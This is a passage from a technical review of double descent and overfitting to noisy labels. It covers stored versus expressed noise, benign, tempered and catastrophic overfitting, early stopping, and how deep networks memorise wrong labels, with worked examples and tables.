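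The dispute also concerns how much the peak matters in practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent depends on plotting error against parameter count and should not appear under appropriate regularization. They add that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and they see its main value as a test for broader theories of learning. Both also co-wrote *A U-turn on Double Descent*, so the two papers are not independent. But the table's ridge column, which has no peak, supports their claim about regularization.

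Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, attribute much of the peak to using a single fitted model. The pronounced peak disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many neural networks sampled according to how well they fit the data.

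## Memorising wrong labels without repeating them on new inputs

A model can fit a wrong label (premise 2) without the fitted error changing its predictions much at new inputs (premise 3), although the classical account treats the two as one process. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak directions, the model fitted every wrong label exactly, but only about 1% of each error reached a new prediction. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) measures the two steps separately for classifiers. The first measure is stored noise, the information a trained model holds about the random part of its training labels. The second is expressed information, which is how much the model's predictions at new inputs depend on the particular training set.

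### Why every interpolating model stores the same amount

Both quantities use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability q, the entropy is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with a 20% chance of being wrong has 0.72 bits.

Suppose we know the training inputs and the true class probabilities, but not the labels. The label errors are independent, so our uncertainty about the n labels is nH bits, where H is the average entropy of one label. If we then receive an interpolating model, we can recover every label by running it on the training inputs, which leaves no uncertainty. The model therefore stores exactly nH bits of label noise, regardless of its design or its predictions on other inputs. A model that fits nearly all its labels stores nearly as much.

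The amount of label noise a model stores, like its classical degrees of freedom, cannot distinguish a good interpolating model from a bad one. The degrees of freedom equal n for every interpolating model. Nikolaou points out that one family of theoretical guarantees bounds test error by the information in a model's parameters. When labels are noisy, these guarantees cannot distinguish good interpolating models from bad ones either.

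### Expressed information and excess risk

Expressed information at a new input x is the entropy of the predictions a method makes at x when it is trained many times, each time on a fresh training set. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction. With two classes, it is 0.72 bits if 20% of the training sets lead to the less common prediction.

The most common prediction at x is the modal prediction. If it is not the class that is truly more probable at x, the method has modal bias there. With two classes, let q(x) be the true probability of the first class, and let d(x) be the share of training sets whose prediction differs from the modal one. Then

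excess risk = average over new inputs of |2q(x) − 1| × (d(x) where the modal prediction is right, 1 − d(x) where it is wrong)

The first factor is how much the error rate rises when the method chooses the less probable class. If the classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that choice raises the error rate at x from 0.1 to 0.9, or by 0.8. The second factor, d(x), is how often the method makes that choice. Expressed information determines d(x), because d(x) is at most one half and entropy rises steadily up to that point. With more than two classes, Nikolaou proves upper and lower limits on excess risk instead of an equality.

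For two classes, d(x) is a variance measure Pedro Domingos proposed in 2000. Expressing it as an entropy gives it the same units as stored noise. Expressed information also includes every other effect of the training set, such as the choice of inputs, so it can be positive even if all the labels are correct.

### Five learners that fit the same noise

Nikolaou's main example has 16 irrelevant yes/no features and one useful feature with eight possible values. The true class depends only on whether the useful feature is in the upper half of its range. Random flips corrupt 20% of the labels when that feature is even and 10% when it is odd, so the lowest possible test error is 0.15. The average label entropy is 0.595 bits, and a model that fits all n = 4,096 training examples exactly stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

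The table compares five learners. The first is Nikolaou's own construction, explained below. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors.

| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
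| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

All five have a training error of about 0.001, which comes from a few identical inputs with conflicting labels. Their excess risks, however, differ by a factor of more than 100. Across 120 combinations of learner, noise level and sample size, excess risk had a rank correlation of 0.96 with expressed information and 0.14 with training error. The formula almost guarantees a high correlation when modal bias is small, so the small modal bias is more informative than the correlation. It was at most 0.0004 for the interpolating learners in this example.

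Expressed information also follows the double-descent curve. Nikolaou fitted minimum-norm regressions on random features to 512 examples of the same task. Excess risk was 0.034 with 64 features, 0.33 with 528 and 0.099 with 4,096. Expressed information at those widths was 0.26, 0.98 and 0.57 bits. Stored noise is the same at every width at which the model interpolates, so it cannot explain the fall in excess risk after the peak.

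### Copying the nearest label

The nearest-neighbour rule predicts the label of the closest training example. Suppose the input fully determines the class, and random flips corrupt 20% of the training labels. With a large sample, the closest example almost always has the same true class as the new input, but its label is still wrong 20% of the time. About 20% of predictions are therefore wrong when measured against clean labels. Adding more data does not lower this error rate, because the label of a closer neighbour is just as likely to be wrong.

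If the test labels contain the same noise, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of predictions count as wrong, by the same calculation as for the earlier decision tree that reproduces every training label. The best possible classifier is wrong on 20%, so the excess risk is 0.12. The two-class formula gives the same answer, because choosing the wrong class raises the error probability by |2 × 0.8 − 1| = 0.6 and the rule does so 20% of the time. The rule expresses 0.72 bits of noise per prediction, the same amount it stores per training label.

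In Nikolaou's example, where the average flip rate is 15%, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.10 for the excess risk. The measured value of 0.125 is higher, probably because the nearest of 4,096 examples often matches the new input on the irrelevant features but not on the useful one.

### Storing labels and voting elsewhere

The memorize-and-smooth learner keeps a table of all its training examples. If an input is in the table, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the useful feature. About 512 examples share each value, and at most about a fifth of their labels are wrong, so the vote is almost never wrong.

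The small remaining error comes from new inputs that match a training example. There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible inputs, so at most 0.8% of new ones do. Copying the stored label raises the risk on these inputs by 0.10 on average, which gives an overall excess risk of about 0.0008, in line with the 0.001 in the table.

This learner shows that a model can memorise every wrong label and repeat almost none of them on new inputs, but Nikolaou designed it for this task and specified which feature matters. Real networks have to find the useful pattern themselves, and they may not store wrong labels in a separate table. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models trained with noisy labels on four-digit addition and on questions that require combining two facts. The models still computed the correct intermediate results when they returned a memorised wrong answer, and disrupting that computation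 also impaired their recall of the memorised answers. In the addition task, the models had fitted the wrong labels by slightly shifting existing patterns of neuron activity.

### Averaging independently trained models

Suppose we train several nearest-neighbour models on separate training sets, each with 20% wrong labels, and take a majority vote. Each model copies its label from a different training example, so their mistakes are independent. The vote is wrong on 10.4% of new inputs with three models, 2.0% with nine and 0.04% with 25. A single model that takes a majority vote of its three, nine or 25 nearest neighbours does equally well on a large sample, but it no longer interpolates the training data.

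Averaging models reduces expressed information but does not change the modal prediction, so it does not remove modal bias. Where the modal prediction is wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single model. For example, if each of 25 models independently predicts the wrong class 70% of the time at some input, their majority vote is wrong 98% of the time.

For voting to help, the models must also be affected by different wrong labels. Nearest-neighbour models that share one training set all copy the same wrong label, so a vote changes nothing. A random forest partly avoids this by resampling its data. Each training example appears in about 63% of the resamples, so most trees reproduce its label at its own input, and the forest can interpolate the training data. At a new input, the trees' predictions depend on different nearby examples, and many of the errors cancel.

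Nikolaou tested voting on five real datasets after flipping 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels. The vote of 12 copies of a model, each trained on a random half of the data with fresh flips, beat a single copy in all 20 combinations of dataset and noise level. On handwritten digits, the gain rose from 2.7 percentage points without added noise to 15 points with 30% noise.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

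*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by their test error as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Class | Limit of test error | Example of an interpolating method |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest any predictor could reach | Weighted averaging in which a training label's weight becomes infinite at its own input |
| Tempered | Higher than the lowest possible, but still useful | Nearest neighbour |
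| Catastrophic | Infinite for numerical labels, random guessing for classes | A polynomial through every point |

Nikolaou adapts these classes but calls overfitting catastrophic whenever modal bias does not vanish. A method whose modal prediction stays wrong on 1% of inputs would be catastrophic by that definition but tempered by the definition of Mallinar and colleagues, which better describes the size of the damage.

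They also introduce the noise profile, a curve of limiting test error against the amount of noise added to the training labels. Error here is measured on clean labels. A benign method has a flat profile at the lowest possible error. For the nearest-neighbour rule with two classes, the profile is a straight line, so 10% wrong labels give 10% error and 20% give 20%.

### Noise profiles of kernels and deep networks

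Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of training labels, using a function called a kernel to score the similarity of two inputs. It is equivalent to linear regression on a long, often infinite, list of features, so the variances of those features along different directions determine how it handles noise. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, and there is no ridge penalty, Mallinar and colleagues find that

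test error → ασ², so excess risk → (α − 1)σ²

Overfitting is tempered when the feature variances, sorted from largest to smallest, fall as a power of their rank. It is catastrophic when they fall faster than any such power, as they do for the widely used Gaussian kernel. A positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign, and so does the very slow decay of the variances in the benign overfitting theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

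The Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak at each training input, has α = 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional inputs. Its predicted excess risk is therefore σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The result relies on an approximation, and its constant can be wrong. In one dimension it gives σ², but the fitted curve there approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, which have an excess risk of two thirds of σ². The predicted classes did match simulations with pure-noise labels. Test error fell towards the minimum for a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty, levelled off for the Laplace kernel, and grew for the Gaussian kernel without a penalty.

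Mallinar and colleagues then trained image networks until they fitted every training label. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with either two classes (animals and vehicles) or all ten, test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Results were similar for house-number photographs and handwritten digits. Plots of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one, as for the nearest-neighbour rule. Mallinar and colleagues leave the reason open. Networks whose training was stopped before they fitted the noise came close to benign behavior.

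Even a very simple task gave a tempered profile. Although every input had the same true class, a three-layer network trained on ten-dimensional inputs with a few flipped labels did not learn to predict that class everywhere. These experiments used datasets of moderate size at most, so they only estimate the large-data limit. In a consistent theoretical result, *Deep lifts* (2026) derives an error guarantee for neural networks that has a floor proportional to the share of corrupted labels, even if an adversary chooses the errors.

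### Input dimension

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) analyze the same simple task for two-layer networks. Every true label is +1, and each training label flips to −1 with probability p. They assume that training leads towards networks that separate the two classes with small parameters, as earlier theory predicts.

With one-dimensional inputs, overfitting is tempered. At a wrongly labelled point between two correctly labelled ones, the network's output is −1, and it rises in a straight line to +1 at the training point on either side. The network therefore misclassifies new inputs in about half of each gap, and its clean error is roughly proportional to p. This holds for any network width that allows interpolation.

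When the input dimension is much larger than the square of the number of training examples, overfitting is benign if the rate of wrong labels, p, is small enough. Training inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another. The network can fit most labels with one positive constant and correct the few wrong labels individually, which takes smaller parameters than fitting all the correct labels one by one. A new input is also nearly perpendicular to every training input, so the corrections barely affect its prediction.

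Kornowski and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden units and no constant terms misclassifies at least half of new inputs if it fits even one wrong label. In their experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, overfitting in networks with constant terms changed gradually from tempered to nearly benign as the input dimension rose. When p, the probability that a training label is wrong, was close to one half, the clean error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested.

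Most real datasets have many more examples than these proofs allow. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the dimension to be much larger than the number of examples.

### The ratio of parameters to data

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied linear classifiers on two overlapping clouds of points. They kept a constant ratio of parameters to examples, above 1, as both numbers grew. With clean labels, the interpolating classifier's error fell to zero. With a fixed share of flipped labels, the error stayed above a positive constant, and their lower bound on it shrinks as the ratio grows. Earlier work had shown that overfitting is benign in such problems when parameters grow much faster than examples.

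They found a similar effect of size in image networks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, making the network up to four times wider raised its accuracy at the end of training but hardly changed the best accuracy it reached during training. Nikolaou's results fit this too. A network with 512 hidden units had an excess risk of 0.051 with 256 examples and 0.075 with 4,096 examples, when it had one-sixteenth as many parameters per example.

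Kornowski and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units. One possible reason is that each extra parameter in a linear classifier comes with an extra input feature, while widening a network leaves the input dimension unchanged. Wen and colleagues say it remains unclear how parameter counts in the two kinds of model relate.

They also trained a network with about 10 million parameters on ImageNet's million or so photographs for 500 passes instead of the usual 90. Its validation loss fell at first and then rose, whereas the loss of a smaller network trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels did not rise in this way. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's label errors. But the two experiments also differ in their images, number of classes and network design, so the comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

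### Choosing a model without held-out labels

Training error cannot rank interpolating models because it is zero for all of them, and held-out labels may be as noisy as the training labels. Nikolaou proposes choosing among training methods by expressed information instead. The procedure splits the training data into two halves, trains each method once on each half, and selects the method whose two models agree most often on unlabeled inputs. With two classes and no modal bias, more disagreement generally means more excess risk.

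The halves must not overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, each example belongs to four of the five training sets, so if its label is wrong, four of the five nearest-neighbour models would copy the error, and their agreement would hide it.

The main test used 15 datasets, three kinds of label noise and five random repetitions, for a total of 225 cases. Each case had six candidate models designed to interpolate. Regret is the clean test error of the chosen model minus that of the best candidate, in percentage points. Computing time is given relative to simple holdout validation.

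| Selection method | Regret | Cost | Best candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout validation | 1.36 | 1.00 | 156 of 225 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 1.24 | 164 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.56 | 4.99 | 177 |
| Expressed information, two halves | 0.55 | 1.25 | 181 |
| Expressed information, five overlapping folds | 1.01 | 5.05 | 173 |

Choosing at random had a regret of 8.5 points, and all five methods eliminated most of it. Expressed information matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the compute and no held-out labels.

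The method fails when some candidates are too simple. A model that always predicts "cat" expresses no information, because its prediction never changes. When Nikolaou added simpler and more strongly regularized models, for a total of 19 candidates, the regret from selecting by expressed information rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Excluding the models that did not interpolate helped only partly, because the best candidate was usually among those excluded.

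The method also fails when one class is mislabeled more often than another. All the candidates may then learn the same shifted boundary, so the two halves agree on wrong answers. When the rate of label flips depended on the class, the method's regret was 1.21 points, compared with 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation. Comparing each candidate with the majority prediction of a larger pool of models reduced the regret to 0.57 points.

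The method is unreliable for numerical labels because interpolating regression models can differ greatly in bias. Nikolaou tested small networks on datasets of at most a few thousand examples, so the results do not show whether expressed information can be used to choose between large deep networks.

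## What happens when deep networks are trained on wrong labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained deep networks on standard image datasets with shuffled labels. The networks still reached perfect or nearly perfect training accuracy, and very large ones could fit random labels even on ImageNet. Because random labels contain no pattern, low training error is not evidence that a deep network has found one.

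Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with partly random labels. They trained eight combinations of network and dataset without early stopping or other standard safeguards. When they redrew 80% of the labels at random, about 72% of all labels ended up wrong, because some draws returned the original class. A fully connected network trained on MNIST handwritten digits with these labels classified only 34% of new digits correctly. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, classified 25% of new clothing photographs correctly.

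Uniform errors at this rate leave the best classifier unchanged. But a method that copies the label of a similar training image would be right only about 28% of the time, and these networks did only a little better or slightly worse. They lost accuracy because they memorised individual labels, as in the tempered noise profiles of the previous section.

### Test error as the network grows

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed that the error peak of linear regression has a counterpart in modern networks. They trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs after changing 15% of the training labels to a random wrong class. They varied the network's width (the number of filters in each layer) up to the standard size and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near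 the width at which training error first came close to zero, and then fell again.

They repeated this with noise rates from 0 to 20%. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error only levelled off near the interpolation threshold, and a peak developed as they added noise. More noise also moved the peak to larger networks, because a network needs more capacity to fit labels that follow no pattern. Adding training images, or randomly cropped and mirrored copies of them, moved the peak in the same direction. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) saw the peak rise with the noise rate in smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and almost vanish with the original MNIST labels. On CIFAR-100, however, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak without added noise, so random label errors cannot be the only cause.

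The number of parameters alone can't determine where the peak occurs in a deep network, since the peak moves when only the labels or the training time change. Nakkiran and colleagues instead used effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. They expect the peak where this number is close to n. In ordinary linear regression it equals p, so the peak is expected where p is close to n. They call their hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to choose the cutoff for training error (they used 10%) or to predict how wide the range around the peak will be.

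Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of the peak resembles the one for linear models. At the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit every label, so a few wrong labels can distort the whole function. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that does less damage. Averaging several networks helped most near the threshold, as we would expect if the individual networks were unstable there. They offer this explanation as an intuition and leave the mechanism in deep networks as an open question.

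The peak also complicates premise 5, because extra data can push a network towards the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on noisy CIFAR-10 labels and found a range of widths at which four times as many training images did not lower test error. The effect is extreme in the linear formulas. With 100 parameters, going from 50 to 100 data points raises the variance due to label noise from about σ² to infinity.

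### Test error as training continues

A network fits more labels the longer it trains, so test error can also peak during training. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The smallest network never fitted the noise, and its test error kept falling. The medium one could only just fit the noise, and its error fell and then rose. The largest network's error fell, rose and fell again. With 10% wrong labels, a network's final test error could be lower than its first minimum.

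This double descent over time appeared in every tested setting with added label noise and in none without it. The peak in test error as network size increases is less closely tied to noise, as the results on CIFAR-100 show.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, tracked correctly and wrongly labeled images separately. They changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers. The seven-layer network went through three phases:

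- Up to epoch 100, it learned only the images with correct labels.
- From epoch 100 to about 7,000, it learned the wrong labels as well, and its test loss rose.
- From then until epoch 100,000, its test loss fell, although it still fitted the wrong labels.

The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and fitted the wrong labels just as well, but neither had a second fall, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause one. The networks differed in both depth and number of units, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. Kubo and colleagues call the final state benign overfitting, but they did not increase the amount of data, so they could not test whether the excess risk goes to zero.

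### Why networks usually learn the correct labels first

Networks commonly fit correct labels before wrong ones, as Kubo and colleagues observed. Pictures of frogs share features, so a parameter change that helps a network label one frog correctly usually helps with the others. If 30% of the frogs have random wrong labels, the effects of those labels on the parameters point in many different directions and largely cancel, as independent errors do in an average. The network can fit a wrong label only by learning to distinguish that picture from the other frogs, which takes longer.

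The language models in *Reason to Rote* learned in the same order. One was a four-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, and 5% of the sums had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so partial addition could not produce it. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

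By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to replace these digits with the memorised wrong ones. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all the training answers, both correct and wrong, and solved almost all new sums correctly. The model trained on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", showed a similar pattern. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results, but both rates are low.

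### Choosing when to stop

If the network learns the correct pattern first, we can stop training before it fits the wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the peaks often disappear when training stops at the best moment, because the network then never reaches the threshold. That moment is hard to find because data with wrong training labels rarely come with a clean validation set.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, simply hold out some of the noisy data and stop when accuracy on it stops improving. Suppose there are c classes and a share η of labels changes to a random wrong class. A classifier's error on noisy labels is then

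noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

With ten classes and 15% noise, the noisy error is 0.83 times the clean error plus 0.15. It is much higher than the clean error but falls whenever the clean error falls, so both reach their minimum at the same epoch. For ten classes, this holds at any noise rate below 90%.

Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of label noise has this guarantee. In one of their examples, the errors mixed up particular pairs of classes in 42% of cases. The decision tree that scored best on noisy labels was 18 percentage points less accurate on clean labels than the best tree. Neural networks trained on the same data did much better, and their accuracy on noisy labels peaked at almost the same epoch as their accuracy on clean labels. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training matched using clean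 labels in 93% of cases. Toner and Storkey do not think their theory explains this.

Stopping early greatly improved accuracy in some of these tests and reduced it in others. On MNIST with uniform label noise and the usual classification loss, accuracy was 88% with early stopping based on a noisy validation set and 34% without early stopping. But on CIFAR-10 with errors concentrated on particular wrong classes, training to the end beat early stopping with all six loss functions, even when the validation labels were clean. Toner and Storkey stopped training once ten epochs had passed without improvement, which may have been too soon for these networks.

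A validation set also takes examples away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this by watching the network's predictions on the training images themselves. Their method has three steps:

1. After each epoch, count the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
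3. Stop at the first minimum of the smoothed count, once it has stopped falling for a set number of checks.

The count falls while the network learns the common pattern and its predictions settle. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions become unstable, even on correctly labeled images. In Yuan and colleagues' example, more than half of the correctly labeled images no longer kept the right prediction for eight epochs in a row.

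Across a wide range of datasets, networks and noise rates, the chosen network's test accuracy was within one percentage point of the best at any epoch. In two settings it appears to exceed that best accuracy, which is impossible within a single set of runs, so the smallest differences are not reliable. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the method reached 81.6%, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the data was held out for validation and 77.4% when 30% was held out. Most of that advantage probably comes from training on all the data.

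Neither method detects a second fall in test error, because both stop at the first turning point. The second fall can come far later. In the experiment by Kubo and colleagues, it began 70 times later than when the network started to learn wrong labels.

### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu found the opposite order in modular arithmetic. Their main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and take the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. At the start of training, accuracy rose faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. This happened with several training algorithms, both in networks large enough to interpolate and in smaller ones. The gap was not very large, but it widened as the share of wrong labels fell.

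Liu and Lu trace the effect to full-batch training, in which every update uses all the examples at once. At the start, the changes that would help the network fit the correct labels partly conflict with those that would help it fit the wrong ones. Each update still improves the fit to both groups, but if the wrong labels are few, the network's fit to each of them can improve more per update than its fit to each correct one. These gains accumulate because every update uses the same wrong labels. In the usual training on small random batches, the wrong labels differ from batch to batch, so the updates push the network less steadily towards any one of them. Liu and Lu therefore expect the effect to weaken or disappear.

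To check whether the effect is specific to arithmetic, they trained a three-layer network on MNIST with full batches. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy after the first epoch was 10.9% on wrong labels and 2.9% on correct ones. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because with full batches the first epoch is a single update. A network that classifies 2.9% of digits correctly and has learned nothing about the wrong labels would match a random wrong label in (1 − 0.029)/9, or 10.8%, of cases. After the second epoch, accuracy on correct labels was 46%, so the same calculation gives 6.0% for the wrong labels, close to the measured 6.5%. On MNIST the network seems to have learned almost nothing about the wrong labels in these two epochs.

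The arithmetic result needs another explanation, and part of it is probably the task itself. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so at first the network has no information that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90. Until it learns the rule, correct answers are as arbitrary to it as wrong ones and no easier to learn. By contrast, images of the same class resemble each other from the start, as do sums written as digits.

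The order in which a network learns the rule and memorises its training set matters for early stopping. In modular arithmetic, the networks fitted the whole training set quickly but predicted new sums well only much later, a delay known as grokking. Stopping at the first sign of memorisation would leave a network that had not yet learned the rule.

### What a network retains about the correct answer

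A network that outputs wrong labels it has memorised may still contain the information needed to predict the right ones. Liu and Lu showed this for networks trained with 80% wrong labels. Even at that rate, the correct label is far more common than any single wrong one.

In networks that learn modular addition, the weights connecting a hidden unit to the numbers 0 to 112 tend to rise and fall at a regular frequency. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. The filtered networks were nearly perfect on new sums, while the deleted frequencies could still reproduce most of the wrong labels. In a transformer trained on modular addition with noisy labels, a similar filter raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

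Filtering works only because mathematicians know what the solution to modular addition looks like. When Liu and Lu instead removed whole units that seemed to contribute little to the rule, the improvement was much smaller. The rule and the memorised errors share units, so deleting units cannot separate them cleanly.

In the addition model from *Reason to Rote*, the memorised answer replaced the correct one only in the later layers. Predictions read from the second layer had the correct first digit for about half of the sums with wrong labels and the memorised digit for about 10%. One layer later, these figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model usually completed the rest of the answer correctly, so much of the memorised error lay in that digit.

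Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simple classifier from the activity of a single hidden layer in an image network. For each class, it finds the main directions in which the activity varies across the training images given that label, including those labeled wrongly. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the activity that image produces. When 72% of the training labels were wrong, this classifier scored over 80% on MNIST and about 75% on the clothing photographs, while the network itself scored 34% and 25%. With 20% to 80% of labels redrawn, the classifier built from the best hidden layer beat the network in all but one case. Several other simple classifiers did about as well.

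A classifier that pools many images per class averages out much of the label noise, which explains part of the gain. Early stopping often gave as large a gain. On MNIST, a network kept more than 90% accuracy with 72% of its training labels wrong when training was stopped at the right time.

Umar and colleagues compared hidden layers without using labels. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and checked how near the two images were in another network's. In very wide networks, hidden layers trained on clean labels and on noisy labels had nearly the same neighbours. The neighbours differed more in the final outputs, which suggests that label noise mostly harms the last layer.

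These similarities do not show that the networks had learned useful features despite the noise, because a very wide layer with random, untrained weights already preserves most of the information in an image. Umar and colleagues found that layers trained on clean labels became nearly equivalent to such layers. Training on entirely random labels made the hidden layer slightly worse than leaving it untrained. Ketha and Ramaswamy also found that a hidden layer trained on fully random labels still supported 95% accuracy on MNIST once their classifier had the true labels. This was probably because the information was already in the images and training had not destroyed it.

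Kubo and colleagues looked for internal changes that might cause the second fall in test loss. In the seven-layer network, activity for correctly and wrongly labeled images of the same class became more different in the later layers, and one unit in the second layer became far more active than the rest. They propose that the network compresses the common pattern into a small part of the network and uses the rest to store the wrong labels. But the five-layer network separated the two groups equally well, and all three networks developed a very active unit, so neither change is enough to cause a second fall.

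### When the widest network is not the best

Wider networks usually did better beyond the interpolation threshold in the experiments so far. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that when label noise is high enough relative to the number of training examples, test loss can rise again in very wide networks, a rise they call the final ascent. A network of medium width then has the lowest test loss.

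They observed it with several kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the conditions mattered:

- Stronger weight decay made the rise more pronounced. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, loss followed ordinary double descent with a penalty of 0.0005 and rose at large widths with a penalty of 0.001.
- More data reduced it. With 60% noise on CIFAR-10, the rise appeared when they trained on a twentieth of the images but not on a fifth.
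- Errors concentrated on particular wrong classes could make it worse. On the full CIFAR-10 set, such errors caused a rise at a noise rate of 30%, while uniform errors did not at 40%.

Training methods designed to resist wrong labels also strengthened the effect. With one of them, the rise appeared on the full CIFAR-10 set at only 40% uniform noise.

Xue and colleagues use a simple model to explain the seemingly odd result that penalties against overfitting make large networks look worse. Each input has d numbers, and its label is a linear function of them plus noise. The number of examples is much larger than d. A first layer with fixed random weights turns each input into p features, and ridge regression fits the labels using these features.

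The layer's features are all combinations of the same d inputs, so they vary in at most d independent directions, however wide the layer is. Without a penalty, the formula for the variance from label noise reduces to σ² min(p, d)/n, which is the usual σ²p/n except that it stops growing once p reaches d. In the examples of benign overfitting, by contrast, extra features added independent variation that could absorb the noise.

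Widening the layer makes the features vary more along every direction, so a penalty of fixed size shrinks the fit in each direction less and less, and in the limit it has no effect. The table shows the resulting excess risk, calculated from their model for a signal variance of 1 and enough noise that least squares on the raw inputs would have an excess risk of 0.5. The penalties are in units of n/d.

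| Features per input, p/d | Weak fixed penalty (0.05) | Strong fixed penalty (1) | Penalty that grows with width (0.5 × p/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

With a strong fixed penalty, the risk reaches a clear minimum at medium width and then rises back towards 0.5. With a weak fixed penalty, the rise is barely visible because no width does much better than 0.5. The strong penalty thus makes the final rise larger mainly by improving the medium-width models. If the penalty grows in proportion to the width, the rise disappears and the widest model is the best.

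The model does not cover every case. In Xue and colleagues' simulations with fewer examples than inputs and a very small penalty, the variance from noise rose and then fell as width increased, with no final ascent. These simulations are closer to the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues saw error fall with width, since most of their networks had no weight decay. Liu and Lu's larger networks tended to predict better even with weight decay, but their task followed a strict rule.

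Xue and colleagues also shrank networks by removing randomly chosen weights before training. On car photographs with real labeling errors from the web, keeping an intermediate share of the weights gave the lowest test loss at noise rates of 30% and 70%. In their random-feature model, removing weights is equivalent to a stronger penalty. In neural networks, it lowered the loss further than adjusting the penalty did, so the random-feature model accounts for only part of the effect.

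## Applying the linear formula to a trained network

A deep network's output is approximately linear in its parameters when they change only slightly. The formula that traces a label error through a linear model therefore also works approximately for a trained network that we retrain briefly on noisy labels.

Let f(x) be the network's output at input x. The gradient g(x) is a list of p numbers, the rates at which this output changes with each of the p parameters. If δ is a list of small changes to the parameters, then

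new output at x ≈ f(x) + g(x)·δ

This is a linear model with parameters δ and features g(x). The Jacobian J, whose rows are the gradients at the n training inputs, replaces the input table X.

Consider a network with one hidden unit, two parameters a and b, and output a·b·x. At a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 2x and the gradient is (2x, x). Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and a correct label of 2, but we retrain on the label 2.1. In the linear approximation, the smallest parameter change that fits this label is δ = (0.04, 0.02). The real network then outputs 1.04 × 2.02 = 2.1008, very close to 2.1. If the label were 12, the same calculation would give δ = (4, 2), and the real network would output 5 × 4 = 20 instead of 12.

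### The label-noise formula

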